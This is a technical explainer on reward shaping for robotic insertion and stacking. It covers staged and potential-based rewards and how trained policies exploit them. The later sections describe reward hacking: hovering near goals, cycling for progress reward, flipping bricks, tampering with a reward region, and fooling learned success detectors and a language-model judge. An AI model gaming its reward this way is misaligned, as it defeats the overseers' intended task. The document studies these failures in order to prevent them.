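Straight-line distance to the goal works badly as a reward for insertion, because the goal is at the bottom of the socket and the only way there is through the opening. Suppose the socket is a raised housing 20 mm deep. A plug tip at the opening is 20 mm from the goal. A tip beside the housing, level with the goal, could be only 15 mm away. It would score higher, although it would have to rise before it could go in. Vecerik and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiments, where their algorithm, given a simple distance reward, soon settled on the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening.

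### Rewards in stages

The usual repair is to split the task into stages and measure progress differently in each. For a plug, the stages could be reaching the opening, straightening the plug and pushing it in:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-\tanh(10\,d_o)) & \text{reaching} \\ 0.25 + 0.25\,(1-\theta/\theta_{\max}) & \text{aligning} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,z/L & \text{inserting} \end{cases}$$

$d_o$ is the distance to the opening, $\theta$ is the plug's tilt, $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest tilt allowed for, $z$ is the depth reached and $L$ is the full depth. The numbers are illustrative. Each stage starts at the previous stage's highest score, so the robot never loses reward by moving to the next stage.

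Vecerik and colleagues used two phases, with reaching and aligning combined in the first. They tracked one or more points on the plug's tip, each with a matching point at the opening and another at the bottom of the socket. With several points, a tilted plug shows up as a distance error. Let $D_{\text{goal}}$ be the weighted distance from the tip points to the bottom, $D_{\text{open}}$ the weighted distance from the tip points to the opening, and $L$ the weighted distance from opening to bottom. In slightly condensed notation, the reward is

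$$c_g = \min(D_{\text{goal}},\, L), \qquad c_o = \begin{cases} D_{\text{open}} & \text{if } D_{\text{goal}} \ge L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ -\alpha \log(\beta\,(c_o + c_g)))\bigr) - 1$$

While the plug is outside, $c_g$ stays at $L$ and $c_o$ measures the distance left to the opening. Once the plug is inside, $c_o$ no longer contributes and $c_g$ measures the remaining depth. The sum therefore shrinks throughout a normal insertion. Because of the logarithm, each halving of the remaining distance raises the reward by the same amount, so the last few millimetres still matter. The minimum and maximum keep the logarithmic score between 0 and 1, and subtracting 1 puts the reward between −1 and 0.

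The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the distances at which the score reaches those limits. If the score reaches its minimum at 100 mm and its maximum at 1 mm, a plug 50 mm above a 20 mm deep socket scores −0.92. It scores −0.65 at the opening, −0.50 halfway in and 0 within the last millimetre.

Vecerik and colleagues warn that the weight on each direction needs very careful tuning for the robot to learn the intended task, and that the two phases need a delicate balance. For the plug beside the housing, equal weights give a $D_{\text{goal}}$ of 15 mm. This is less than the socket's depth, so the formula treats the plug as already inside and scores it better than a plug at the opening. If sideways errors count three times as much, $D_{\text{goal}}$ rises to 45 mm and the plug returns to the reaching phase. Its total is then about 69 mm, worse than the 20 mm at the opening. The right weight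 depends on the shape of the socket, so a new connector may need a different weight.

In simulation, every algorithm that Vecerik and colleagues trained with the tuned reward learned all four insertion tasks. But DDPGfD, their method that learns from demonstrations, did nearly as well with the sparse reward, so tuning the reward helped little once the robot had demonstrations.

Longer tasks need more stages. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their full reward had these parts:

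| What the arm has achieved | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving towards the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising with closeness |
| Fingers around the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying the brick to the second one | 0.25 to 0.5, rising with closeness |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Popov and colleagues then tried simpler versions of the reward. With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. When they added a reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm still learned nothing beyond grasping. It learned to stack only with the full version, whose smooth terms guided it from the grasp to the second brick.

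Learning the full task took just under 10 million steps of 50 milliseconds each, which would take one real arm about 139 hours, not counting resets, or 16 arms about 9 hours. Popov and colleagues got a larger reduction in training time by starting each episode somewhere along the path of an already trained controller. The arm then learned from the sparse stacking reward in 1 million steps, or about 14 hours for one arm.

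Designing the reward stages also took several attempts. In some versions the arm learned a grasp that was no use for stacking, and in one it flipped the brick over instead. Popov and colleagues warn that a shaping reward "typically alters the solution to the optimization problem."

### Potential-based shaping

All of these rewards pay the robot for where it is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a way to pay only for changes. The engineer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the task reward:

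$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A robot that moves to a state with higher potential collects the difference, and gives it back if it returns. To see what this does to a whole attempt of $N$ steps, add up the discounted rewards:

$$\tilde G = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$$

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$. These terms cancel, and only the two ends are left:

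$$\tilde G = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. The robot's actions can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping doesn't change how policies rank.

In an example insertion task, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 above the socket, 0.8 at the opening and 0 after the episode ends.

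| Move | Task reward | Shaping | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to above the socket | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Above the socket to the opening | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.198 |
| Opening to fully inserted | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.162 |

The shaped return is 0.61 and the sparse return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. They differ by the starting potential, 0.2. If the robot instead moves above the socket, drifts back to the start and then repeats the successful route, it takes five steps in all. The sparse return falls to 0.656 and the shaped return to 0.456, so the detour lowers both returns by 0.154.

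The critic gives another way to see this, which also covers actions with random outcomes. The value $Q^*$ of acting optimally satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

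This is the same equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is $Q^* - \Phi$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, notes that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward of a different form may change the best policy.

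### Conditions that robot code can break

The proof holds only if the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ vanishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a task with two endings. One had a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other had a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If those potentials are kept, a learner picks the ending with no reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

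On a robot, the leftover term can reward a policy for failing in a state with high potential. Suppose policy A succeeds half the time and otherwise drops the plug where the potential is 0. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise jams at the rim, where the potential is 0.9. If success earns a reward of 1, a finished insertion has a potential of 1, and discounting is negligible, A scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and B scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.34. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode restores the correct order, with A scoring 0.5 and B scoring 0.4.

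In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) proved that in tasks with a goal, all policies that reach the goal within the time limit keep their order even without this correction. The result does not cover policies that sometimes fail, like A and B.

When a time limit cuts off an attempt, Grześ requires the last state's potential to be zero, just as at a real ending. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the critic's target should still include the next state's value if the robot is meant to keep working past the limit. The two rules are compatible, but a program has to follow one of them throughout. A critic trained on shaped rewards estimates the next state's value as $Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')$. If the program includes that value in its target, it must also keep $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the reward so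 that the potential terms cancel. If it leaves that value out at the time limit, it must set the potential to zero. Keeping the value but zeroing the potential makes the target too low by $\gamma\Phi(s')$, which penalizes the robot most for running out of time close to the goal.

The shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ must also use the same discount factor as the critic. The plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ equals the correct term plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, a small extra reward at every step for being in a good state. Suppose a plug sits at a potential of 0.9, and pushing it has an even chance of earning a success reward of 1 or ending the episode in failure. With the plain difference and zero potential at both endings, pushing is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.4. Waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits. With the correct term, pushing is still worth −0.4 but waiting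 forever is worth −0.9, so pushing is the better choice. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which uses a trained potential on real robots, considers the plain difference but adopts the discounted form for a similar reason.

The potential can change during training. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the shaping terms still cancel if each step subtracts the potential computed when the robot arrived in its current state, not a newer value. The best policy then stays the same even if the potential keeps changing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. A replay buffer causes a problem because it mixes rewards from old and new versions of the potential. One remedy is to recompute the shaping terms from the current version whenever the program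 draws a batch.

The same cancellation reduces the effect of measurement noise. If the camera misjudges a position, the error enters two rewards with opposite signs and cancels out of the return, although it still makes the individual rewards noisier. With an ordinary distance reward, the errors stay in the return.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem applies to the best policy, which a robot may need far more practice to find than any lab can provide. It doesn't predict what the robot will have learned after two hours, but understanding how shaping affects the critic helps with that.

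Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that store their values in a table. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but each of its values starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$. The error that drives each update is the same for both:

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$
$$= r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr]$$

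Given the same experience, the two tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. If the learners choose actions by comparing values within a state, as nearly all do, they also behave identically. A potential is therefore an initial guess at the value of each state, which the learner corrects with experience.

Shaping is exactly equivalent to setting the initial values only when the values are stored in a table and the potential is fixed. Setting a neural critic's initial values is hard, so for robots the shaping reward is usually the more practical way to supply the guess. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from returns, Canonaco and colleagues showed that shaping amounts to subtracting a baseline $\Phi(s)$. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

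The best choice of potential is the true optimal value. For a sparse reward of 1 with $n$ steps left, that value is $\gamma^{n-1}$. An arm that is 50 mm from its goal and moves 2 mm per step needs 25 steps, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the potential should be about 0.79. A step that brings the arm 2 mm closer then earns no shaping reward, and a step that makes no progress earns about −0.008. This gives the critic an immediate signal that separates good steps from bad ones, before the value of a distant success has propagated back. Ng, Harada and Russell estimated potentials in a similar way in simulated grid worlds, from the distance to the goal and the average progress per move. For a task with several subgoals, they used the number of subgoals still to be reached. Both kinds of potential cut learning time substantially.

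Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even the ideal potential can fail if the critic starts from the wrong values. In a simulated 25-by-25 grid, a learner with this potential converged quickly when its values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. The ideal potential makes the best action worth exactly 0 after shaping. If all values start at 1, every action turns out worse than its starting value, so the learner has to try them all. If they start at −1, the first poor action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so it repeats that action. Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential to compensate for unsuitable starting values. This works on ordinary steps, but the potential must still be zero at the end of an episode, so the constant becomes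 a bonus or penalty for finishing, regardless of the outcome.

The scale of the potential matters for a related reason. Since the potential drops to zero at the end, the last step of a successful attempt gives a reward of $1 - \Phi(s)$. With a potential of 5 near the goal, this reward is −4, so the robot's first success registers as a large penalty. For a critic that starts at 0, Müller and Kudenko's bounds keep the potential between 0 and 1.

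Small movements can also earn a reward with the wrong sign. A step that raises a positive potential by $\delta$ gets a negative shaping reward whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential falls linearly from 1 at the goal to 0 at a distance of 50 mm, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. At 10 mm from the goal, any step that moves less than 0.4 mm closer gets a penalty, and a careful insertion may contain many such steps. If the potential is negative distance instead, standing still earns a small reward, and so do small enough steps away from the goal. Müller and Kudenko point out that any continuous potential gives some small movements a shaping reward of the wrong sign.

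A poor potential can be worse than none. Wiewiora warned that if initial values are too low, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that a terrible potential can waste exploration, but call the damage limited because the best policy stays the same. That helps little if a real robot uses up its fixed training budget before learning that policy. If an engineer uses straight-line distance as a potential, the theorem holds, but the robot still loses reward at first when it lifts the plug from beside the housing towards the opening, so it could spend its entire two hours of training with the plug beside the housing.

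### Most hand-written rewards carry no guarantee

The distance rewards of Schoettler, Vecerik, Popov and their colleagues all reward position, so the theorem does not cover them. Such a reward can rank failure above success even when the code is correct. Suppose the reward at each step of a 100-step episode is minus the distance to the goal in metres. One robot descends at once and jams 5 mm short, which lowers its return by about 0.48 over the remaining 95 or so steps. Another loses 1.0 by spending 20 steps aligning the plug at a height of 5 cm, then inserts it fully. The descent lowers both returns by about the same amount, so the robot that fails has the higher return. It would keep that advantage in episodes of up to about 200 steps.

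*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that paying a bonus only once for reaching a milestone stops the learner from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which route the learner prefers. Bonuses paid at every step are worse because they can favour longer episodes.

An engineer can convert a hand-written score to the safe, potential-based form with one line of code, by using the score as $\Phi$ and rewarding its discounted change. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two forms using a tracking reward for a walking humanoid. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026), which trains a robot to push objects into positions where it can grasp them, begins with a reward for closeness and replaces it with a potential, on the grounds that rewarding closeness itself can make learning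 slow. The converted term cannot define the task by itself, so the engineer still needs a success detector. Without a separate success reward, the original return is always zero and every policy gets the same shaped return, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) reported that potential-based shaping was rare in practice. The method has since become more common in work with trained potentials, such as *Event2Reward* and *Beyond Pixels* (2026).

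### When shaping reduces the data a robot needs

Gupta and colleagues also worked out when this kind of prior knowledge should speed up learning. They assume that the engineer has a guess $\tilde V(s)$ for the value of each state, and that the true value is at most $\beta$ times the guess. Their algorithm modifies a standard method that gives the learner a bonus for rarely tried actions. It shrinks the bonus in states with a low guess and caps the learner's value estimates at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. If even the capped value of an action is clearly lower than what the learner can get elsewhere, the learner soon stops trying that action and no longer visits the states reachable only through it.

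Over $T$ attempts, the total shortfall compared with the best policy is then at most roughly

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an attempt, $\tilde V_{\max}$ the largest guess, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|S_{\text{left}}|$ the number of states that the guess cannot rule out. This leaves out logarithmic factors and a term that grows more slowly. The average shortfall per attempt shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$, so by this bound the number of attempts needed is proportional to $|S_{\text{left}}|$ and to $\beta^2$. Ruling out half the states halves the practice. With the same guess, a $\beta$ of 1.5 instead of 1 multiplies it by 2.25.

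Results in simulated mazes were consistent with this. Shaping helped a lot when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the learner could ignore the other half. It helped much less when the learner started at the opposite end and had only one way to go. A poor guess did little harm in an open grid unless it was very poor, but it slowed learning considerably in corridors, where only a few paths led to the goal.

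These results come from small mazes, and the algorithm uses the guess in its bonus and its cap instead of adding it to the reward, so we cannot use them to predict the hours saved on a real arm. The same reasoning probably applies there, though. A dense reward has few irrelevant states left to rule out when the arm starts 6 cm from the socket, is confined to a small box and is given 20 demonstrations, but many more when the arm first has to find the plug, pick it up and carry it across the table.

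## How do policies exploit shaping terms?

Training makes any behaviour that raises the return more frequent, whether or not the designer intended it. Engineers call it reward exploitation when a robot earns a high reward without doing the intended task. This can happen without any intention to cheat if the robot comes across an easier way to collect the reward, and a shaping term usually offers more of these than a reward for the finished task does. DeepMind (2020) gathered around 60 examples from across the field. On robots, these failures have several causes, and a fix for one often does not help with another.

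### Getting stuck short of the goal

In their initial experiments, Vecerik and colleagues saw a plug settle against the outside of the socket. This is the mildest case, because full insertion would still have earned more reward. They don't say whether these experiments ran on the real arm or in simulation.

In the earlier example of a plug tip beside the housing, the distance reward is −0.015 per step. Lifting the plug to the height of the rim lowers the reward to −0.025, so a learner that improves by small changes keeps the plug beside the housing, which is a local optimum. A larger reward for success does not help, because the robot never receives it. Demonstrations help, as does a reward that measures distance along the path the plug must take.

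Popov and colleagues met a related problem with their simulated brick-stacking arm. In one version of the reward, the arm picked up the first brick but never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began. Their final reward still makes stacking risky. Holding the brick just above the second one earns almost 0.5 per step, and a finished stack earns 1. With 100 steps left, holding is worth about 50 and stacking about 100, ignoring discounting. If a failed attempt knocks the brick away and the arm earns nothing more, trying to stack is the better choice only if it succeeds more than half the time. A half-trained arm that succeeds once in ten attempts would average 10 for trying and 50 for holding. But the arm can pick the brick up again, which lowers the success rate it needs, and the simulated arm did learn to stack with this reward.

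### Measurements that miss the error

Schoettler and colleagues found a clear case on a real arm. Their image reward was based on a photograph of the finished insertion, and ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes taught the policy to move the plug down in front of the socket or behind it, where the camera image nearly matched the photograph.

The geometry of a single camera makes this easy. Suppose the camera is 50 cm away and its image, 32 pixels wide as in this experiment, covers 16 cm of the scene. Moving a 2 cm plug 1 cm sideways shifts it by two pixels in the image. Moving it 1 cm along the line of sight changes its apparent size by only about 2%, or less than a tenth of a pixel. The reward therefore penalises sideways errors but barely changes with depth errors, although either makes the insertion fail.

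A residual policy, which adds a learned correction to the action of a fixed controller, solved the problem. The fixed controller pulled the plug towards the socket more strongly sideways than downwards, so the plug was already centred when it came down. However, this controller has to know where the socket is, and one attraction of the image reward was that it avoided position measurements.

Schoettler and colleagues' hand-written dense reward helped ordinary reinforcement learning make more initial progress but made full insertion harder to achieve. They suggest that the more complex reward gave the policy competing goals. The force term is a plausible cause. It subtracts 0.1 per unit of vertical force until the plug is in, while the distance term subtracts 100 per metre. If the force is in newtons, a 10 N push reduces the reward at each step as much as being a centimetre further away. These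 connectors need considerable force to overcome friction, so the robot has to accept a lower reward just before it succeeds.

### Rewards for a stand-in subgoal

Popov and colleagues' simulated arm flipped the brick instead of stacking it because the grasping reward was computed from the wrong reference point on the brick, which DeepMind identifies as the underside. The designers had used the underside's height as a sign that the arm was holding the brick, but the underside also rises when the arm flips the brick over, which is much easier than picking it up and placing it.

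The sign was reliable for all the behaviour the designers had imagined, but it failed once training began to select for it. Adding conditions, such as requiring the brick to be upright and between the fingers, prevents this particular exploit. Each condition requires another measurement, which a simulator provides directly but a real robot may need another camera or sensor to obtain. The same arm also learned a grip that achieved the subgoal but made stacking impossible.

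### Collecting the same progress twice

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, as Klassen quotes them, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point. If the goal is far off, a lap with a 50 m radius brings the bicycle 100 m closer and then takes it 100 m away again. Because the bicycle is not punished for moving away, each lap earns the same reward as 100 m of real progress.

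Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a row of positions. Every move earns −1, a move to the right earns an extra 3, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100. One step right and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting a learner can collect more than 100 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring positions. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right, the step back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as two moves with no extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that do not have this potential-based form.

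### Hovering beside the socket

A robot can also collect a dense reward repeatedly by standing still. Suppose a plug is at the opening of a socket 20 mm deep. At each step the robot earns $1-\tanh(10\,d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the bottom in metres. Full insertion adds a success bonus of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. The discount factor is 0.99.

At the opening the dense reward is 0.803, so hovering there for the whole episode returns

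$$0.803 \times \frac{1-0.99^{100}}{1-0.99} \approx 50.9$$

A prompt insertion takes ten steps of 2 mm. The dense reward rises from 0.82 to 1 on the way down and sums to 8.7 after discounting. The bonus adds 0.91, for a total of 9.6. Hovering earns more than five times as much because the reward stops after a successful insertion. Hovering is therefore the better policy under this reward, so better exploration would not fix the problem, and a better learner would find hovering sooner.

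Three repairs reverse the order.

| Reward | Hovering | Inserting |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward, bonus of 1 | 50.9 | 9.6 |
| Change in potential, bonus of 1 | −0.80 | 0.11 |
| Dense reward, bonus of 50 | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| Dense reward, bonus of 1, episode continues after success | 50.9 | 63.4 |

The first repair uses the same score as a potential, with zero potential at the end of every episode. Both returns then equal the sparse return minus the starting potential, as the shaping theorem requires. But the reward signal is much weaker. Moving 2 mm down from the opening now earns 0.011 and staying still earns −0.008, a difference of about 0.02. A camera error of 1 mm shifts the reward by about 0.01, half of that difference. The errors cancel over a whole episode, but the critic has to average over many noisy steps to distinguish a good move from no move.

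The second repair, a larger bonus, needs no change to the dense reward. Here the bonus must exceed 46 if the robot always succeeds when it tries. If it succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed try ends the episode with about the same dense reward as a successful one, the bonus must exceed $46/p$. For a half-trained policy that succeeds one time in ten, that is about 460. The required bonus also depends on settings that engineers change for other reasons. With 1,000 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.998, it is about 344 even for a policy that always succeeds. A larger bonus also increases the reward the robot receives when the success detector wrongly reports a success.

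The third repair lets the robot keep earning the maximum reward of 1 per step once the plug is in place, but it uses more robot time. At ten steps a second, the remaining 90 steps take nine seconds, so 500 successful attempts would add 75 minutes of waiting.

### Ending the attempt early

Time penalties create the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the plug is in, and pressing too hard triggers the arm's protective stop, which ends the episode. A careful insertion that takes 60 steps has a return of −45.3, while slamming the plug into the housing at step 5 has a return of −4.9. The policy therefore learns to crash, which damages parts on a real robot.

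The remedy from the first section was a crash penalty equal to the total penalty for continuing forever, which is 100 at this discount factor. It removes the incentive to crash, but can make the robot avoid contact, depending on how the code handles the time limit. Suppose a push takes 20 steps and then either succeeds, with probability $p$, or triggers the stop. Its expected return is $-100 + 81.8\,p$. If the program treats a 100-step time limit as a real ending, waiting until the limit returns −63.4, so a push is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. If the critic's target includes the value of continuing past the limit, waiting forever returns −100, so a push is worth trying if it has any chance of success.

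The ordinary 1-or-0 reward avoids both incentives, since hovering and crashing both earn nothing. Its weak point is the success detector.

### When the success detector is wrong

A policy can exploit a sparse reward by finding situations in which the success detector gives a false positive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the example of robots that trigger a sensor without completing the task. A position check can be exploited this way if a part such as a plug can slip, because the gripper may reach the goal position while the part slides up between its fingers.

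Even a small error rate matters early in training, when real successes are rare. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeed and $f$ the share of failures that the detector accepts. If it catches every real success, the share of rewards that are genuine is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With $f$ at 1%, this gives:

| Attempts that really succeed | Rewards that are genuine |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
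| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

If a success detector accepts 1% of failed attempts, a policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts receives about ten false rewards for each real one. The error rate per attempt is usually higher than the rate per image, because the detector usually checks every image of an attempt. If it wrongly accepts one failed image in 1,000 and the errors are independent, it accepts almost 10% of failed attempts that are 100 images long. The share is usually lower in practice because neighbouring images look alike. Demonstrations and corrections make real successes common from the start, so a smaller share of the rewards is false. This may be why HIL-SERL reached 100% success with image classifiers that were only somewhat more than 95% accurate.

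The table also assumes that $f$ stays fixed, but training changes it even though the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector accepts failures only when the gripper hides the socket from the camera, which happens in 1% of early attempts. Those attempts earn a reward, so the policy repeats them. Once the policy hides the socket every time, the detector accepts every failure.

Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous than random ones. Evidence from training language models supports this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers flipped the verdicts of an automatic checker. In one, wrong verdicts on up to 40% of questions mostly slowed or mildly weakened learning, though one model collapsed at 30%. In another, the policy found a flaw in the judge, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. Empty answers made up 88% of the false positives in that experiment.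 The review concludes that a policy can exploit a systematic error if it can reach whatever triggers the error.

A policy can discover an exploit while pursuing its intended goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) planted a region where a simulated arm could tamper with its reward, as if by holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal the exploit, but in some episodes the target happened to lie inside the region. The arm went there to reach the target, and a standard algorithm consistently learned to exploit the region. A flaw near the goal is easy to find in the same way, because a good policy spends its time there.

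### Two recent cases with learned detectors

The clearest recent example from real-robot training involves a general-purpose reward model, a network that scores camera images against a written instruction. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. They used reinforcement learning to steer a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. In one run, RoboReward, a model that scores progress from 1 to 5, provided both the reward and the success signal. A score of 5 counted as success and ended the episode. During training, RoboReward registered 6 real successes and 45 false ones, often because the robot had handled the wrong object.

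The success rate on this task still rose to 55%, compared with 85% using the team's own model, Robometer, which reported 18 real successes and no false ones. A harder task required the robot to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the second stage. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. Robometer's developers ran the comparison, using 20 evaluation trials per policy, but the robot's tendency to drop corn outside the pot matches RoboReward's error of counting those drops as successes.

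Robometer has a similar weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL) used it to fine-tune a policy for a simulated robot that had to open the middle of several drawers. The initial policy opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and only the upper drawer in 14%. Training with Robometer raised middle-drawer successes by 10 percentage points and upper-drawer failures by 11. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

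The model could barely distinguish successes from wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This problem was not apparent from the success rate, which looked satisfactory, or from the model's accuracy across all failures, which was 85%. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

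Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each attempt $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger departure. When the departure is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the attempts it competes with. It doesn't have to beat success. A simplified calculation gives every attempt the average score for its outcome and sets $1/\beta$ to 2, which makes the overall shift about the right size:

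| Outcome | Before | Average score | Calculated after | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Both high-scoring outcomes become more common, and the low-scoring failures become less common. Training with RoboReward had the same effect in simulation. Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Training with either Robometer or the completion signal raised the success rate, but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% for the starting policy to 24% with Robometer and only to 10% with the completion signal.

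### Defences and their limits

Giving each stage of a task its own range of rewards stops a robot from lingering in an early stage. Liang and colleagues add their progress estimate, between 0 and 1, to a base reward of −1 per step. Every step before success earns at most 0, so hovering at an estimate of 0.8 earns −0.2 per step. In the corn task, the base is −2 during the first stage, so no first-stage step earns more than a second-stage step. The weakness is the detector that decides when a stage is complete. When RoboReward accepted corn beside the pot, the second stage's higher range increased the reward for that mistake.

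Simpler gates can also block good behaviour. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the reward whenever the robot moved an object the instruction did not name. This failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Potential-based shaping prevents a policy from gaining extra reward by cycling or hovering, and *Beyond Pixels* uses it on real robots to avoid reward exploitation. But it also preserves any errors in the task reward, so if the detector accepts the wrong drawer, the policy still has just as much incentive to choose that drawer.

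The detector can also determine when an episode ends. If each step carries a penalty and a detected success ends the episode, a false positive is worth more because it also stops the penalties. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In simulated drawer attempts, this threshold accepted 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer but only 73% of successes. Requiring the detector to report success in several consecutive images would filter out brief false positives, but not persistent ones such as a wrongly opened upper drawer, which looks the same in every image.

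Training a detector on failures makes it harder to fool. Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on videos from scenes and robots absent from its training data. The average gap between its final scores for successes and failures was 0.08 when the model was trained only to estimate progress. Training it to compare pairs of videos raised the gap to 0.24, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.32. *DenseReward* (2026) synthesises failures for the same purpose and uses the trained model on a real robot only as a shaping term, alongside a separate reward for completing the task.

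The failure examples used to train a reward model have to resemble the failures that the policy will find. Robometer's training data included failed attempts and videos paired with the wrong instruction, but it still confused one drawer with another. Luo and colleagues recommend including examples of the right action on the wrong object. For a plug, the equivalent would be images of the plug beside the socket, behind the socket and half inserted. New failures appear as the policy changes, so examples collected before policy training go out of date.

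The choice of threshold also matters. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) argues for high precision (nearly all reported successes are real), with enough real successes detected for the policy to learn from. A stricter threshold delays the first reward, and missed successes also do harm. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that the frontier model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 2 out of 5 to a real robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it.

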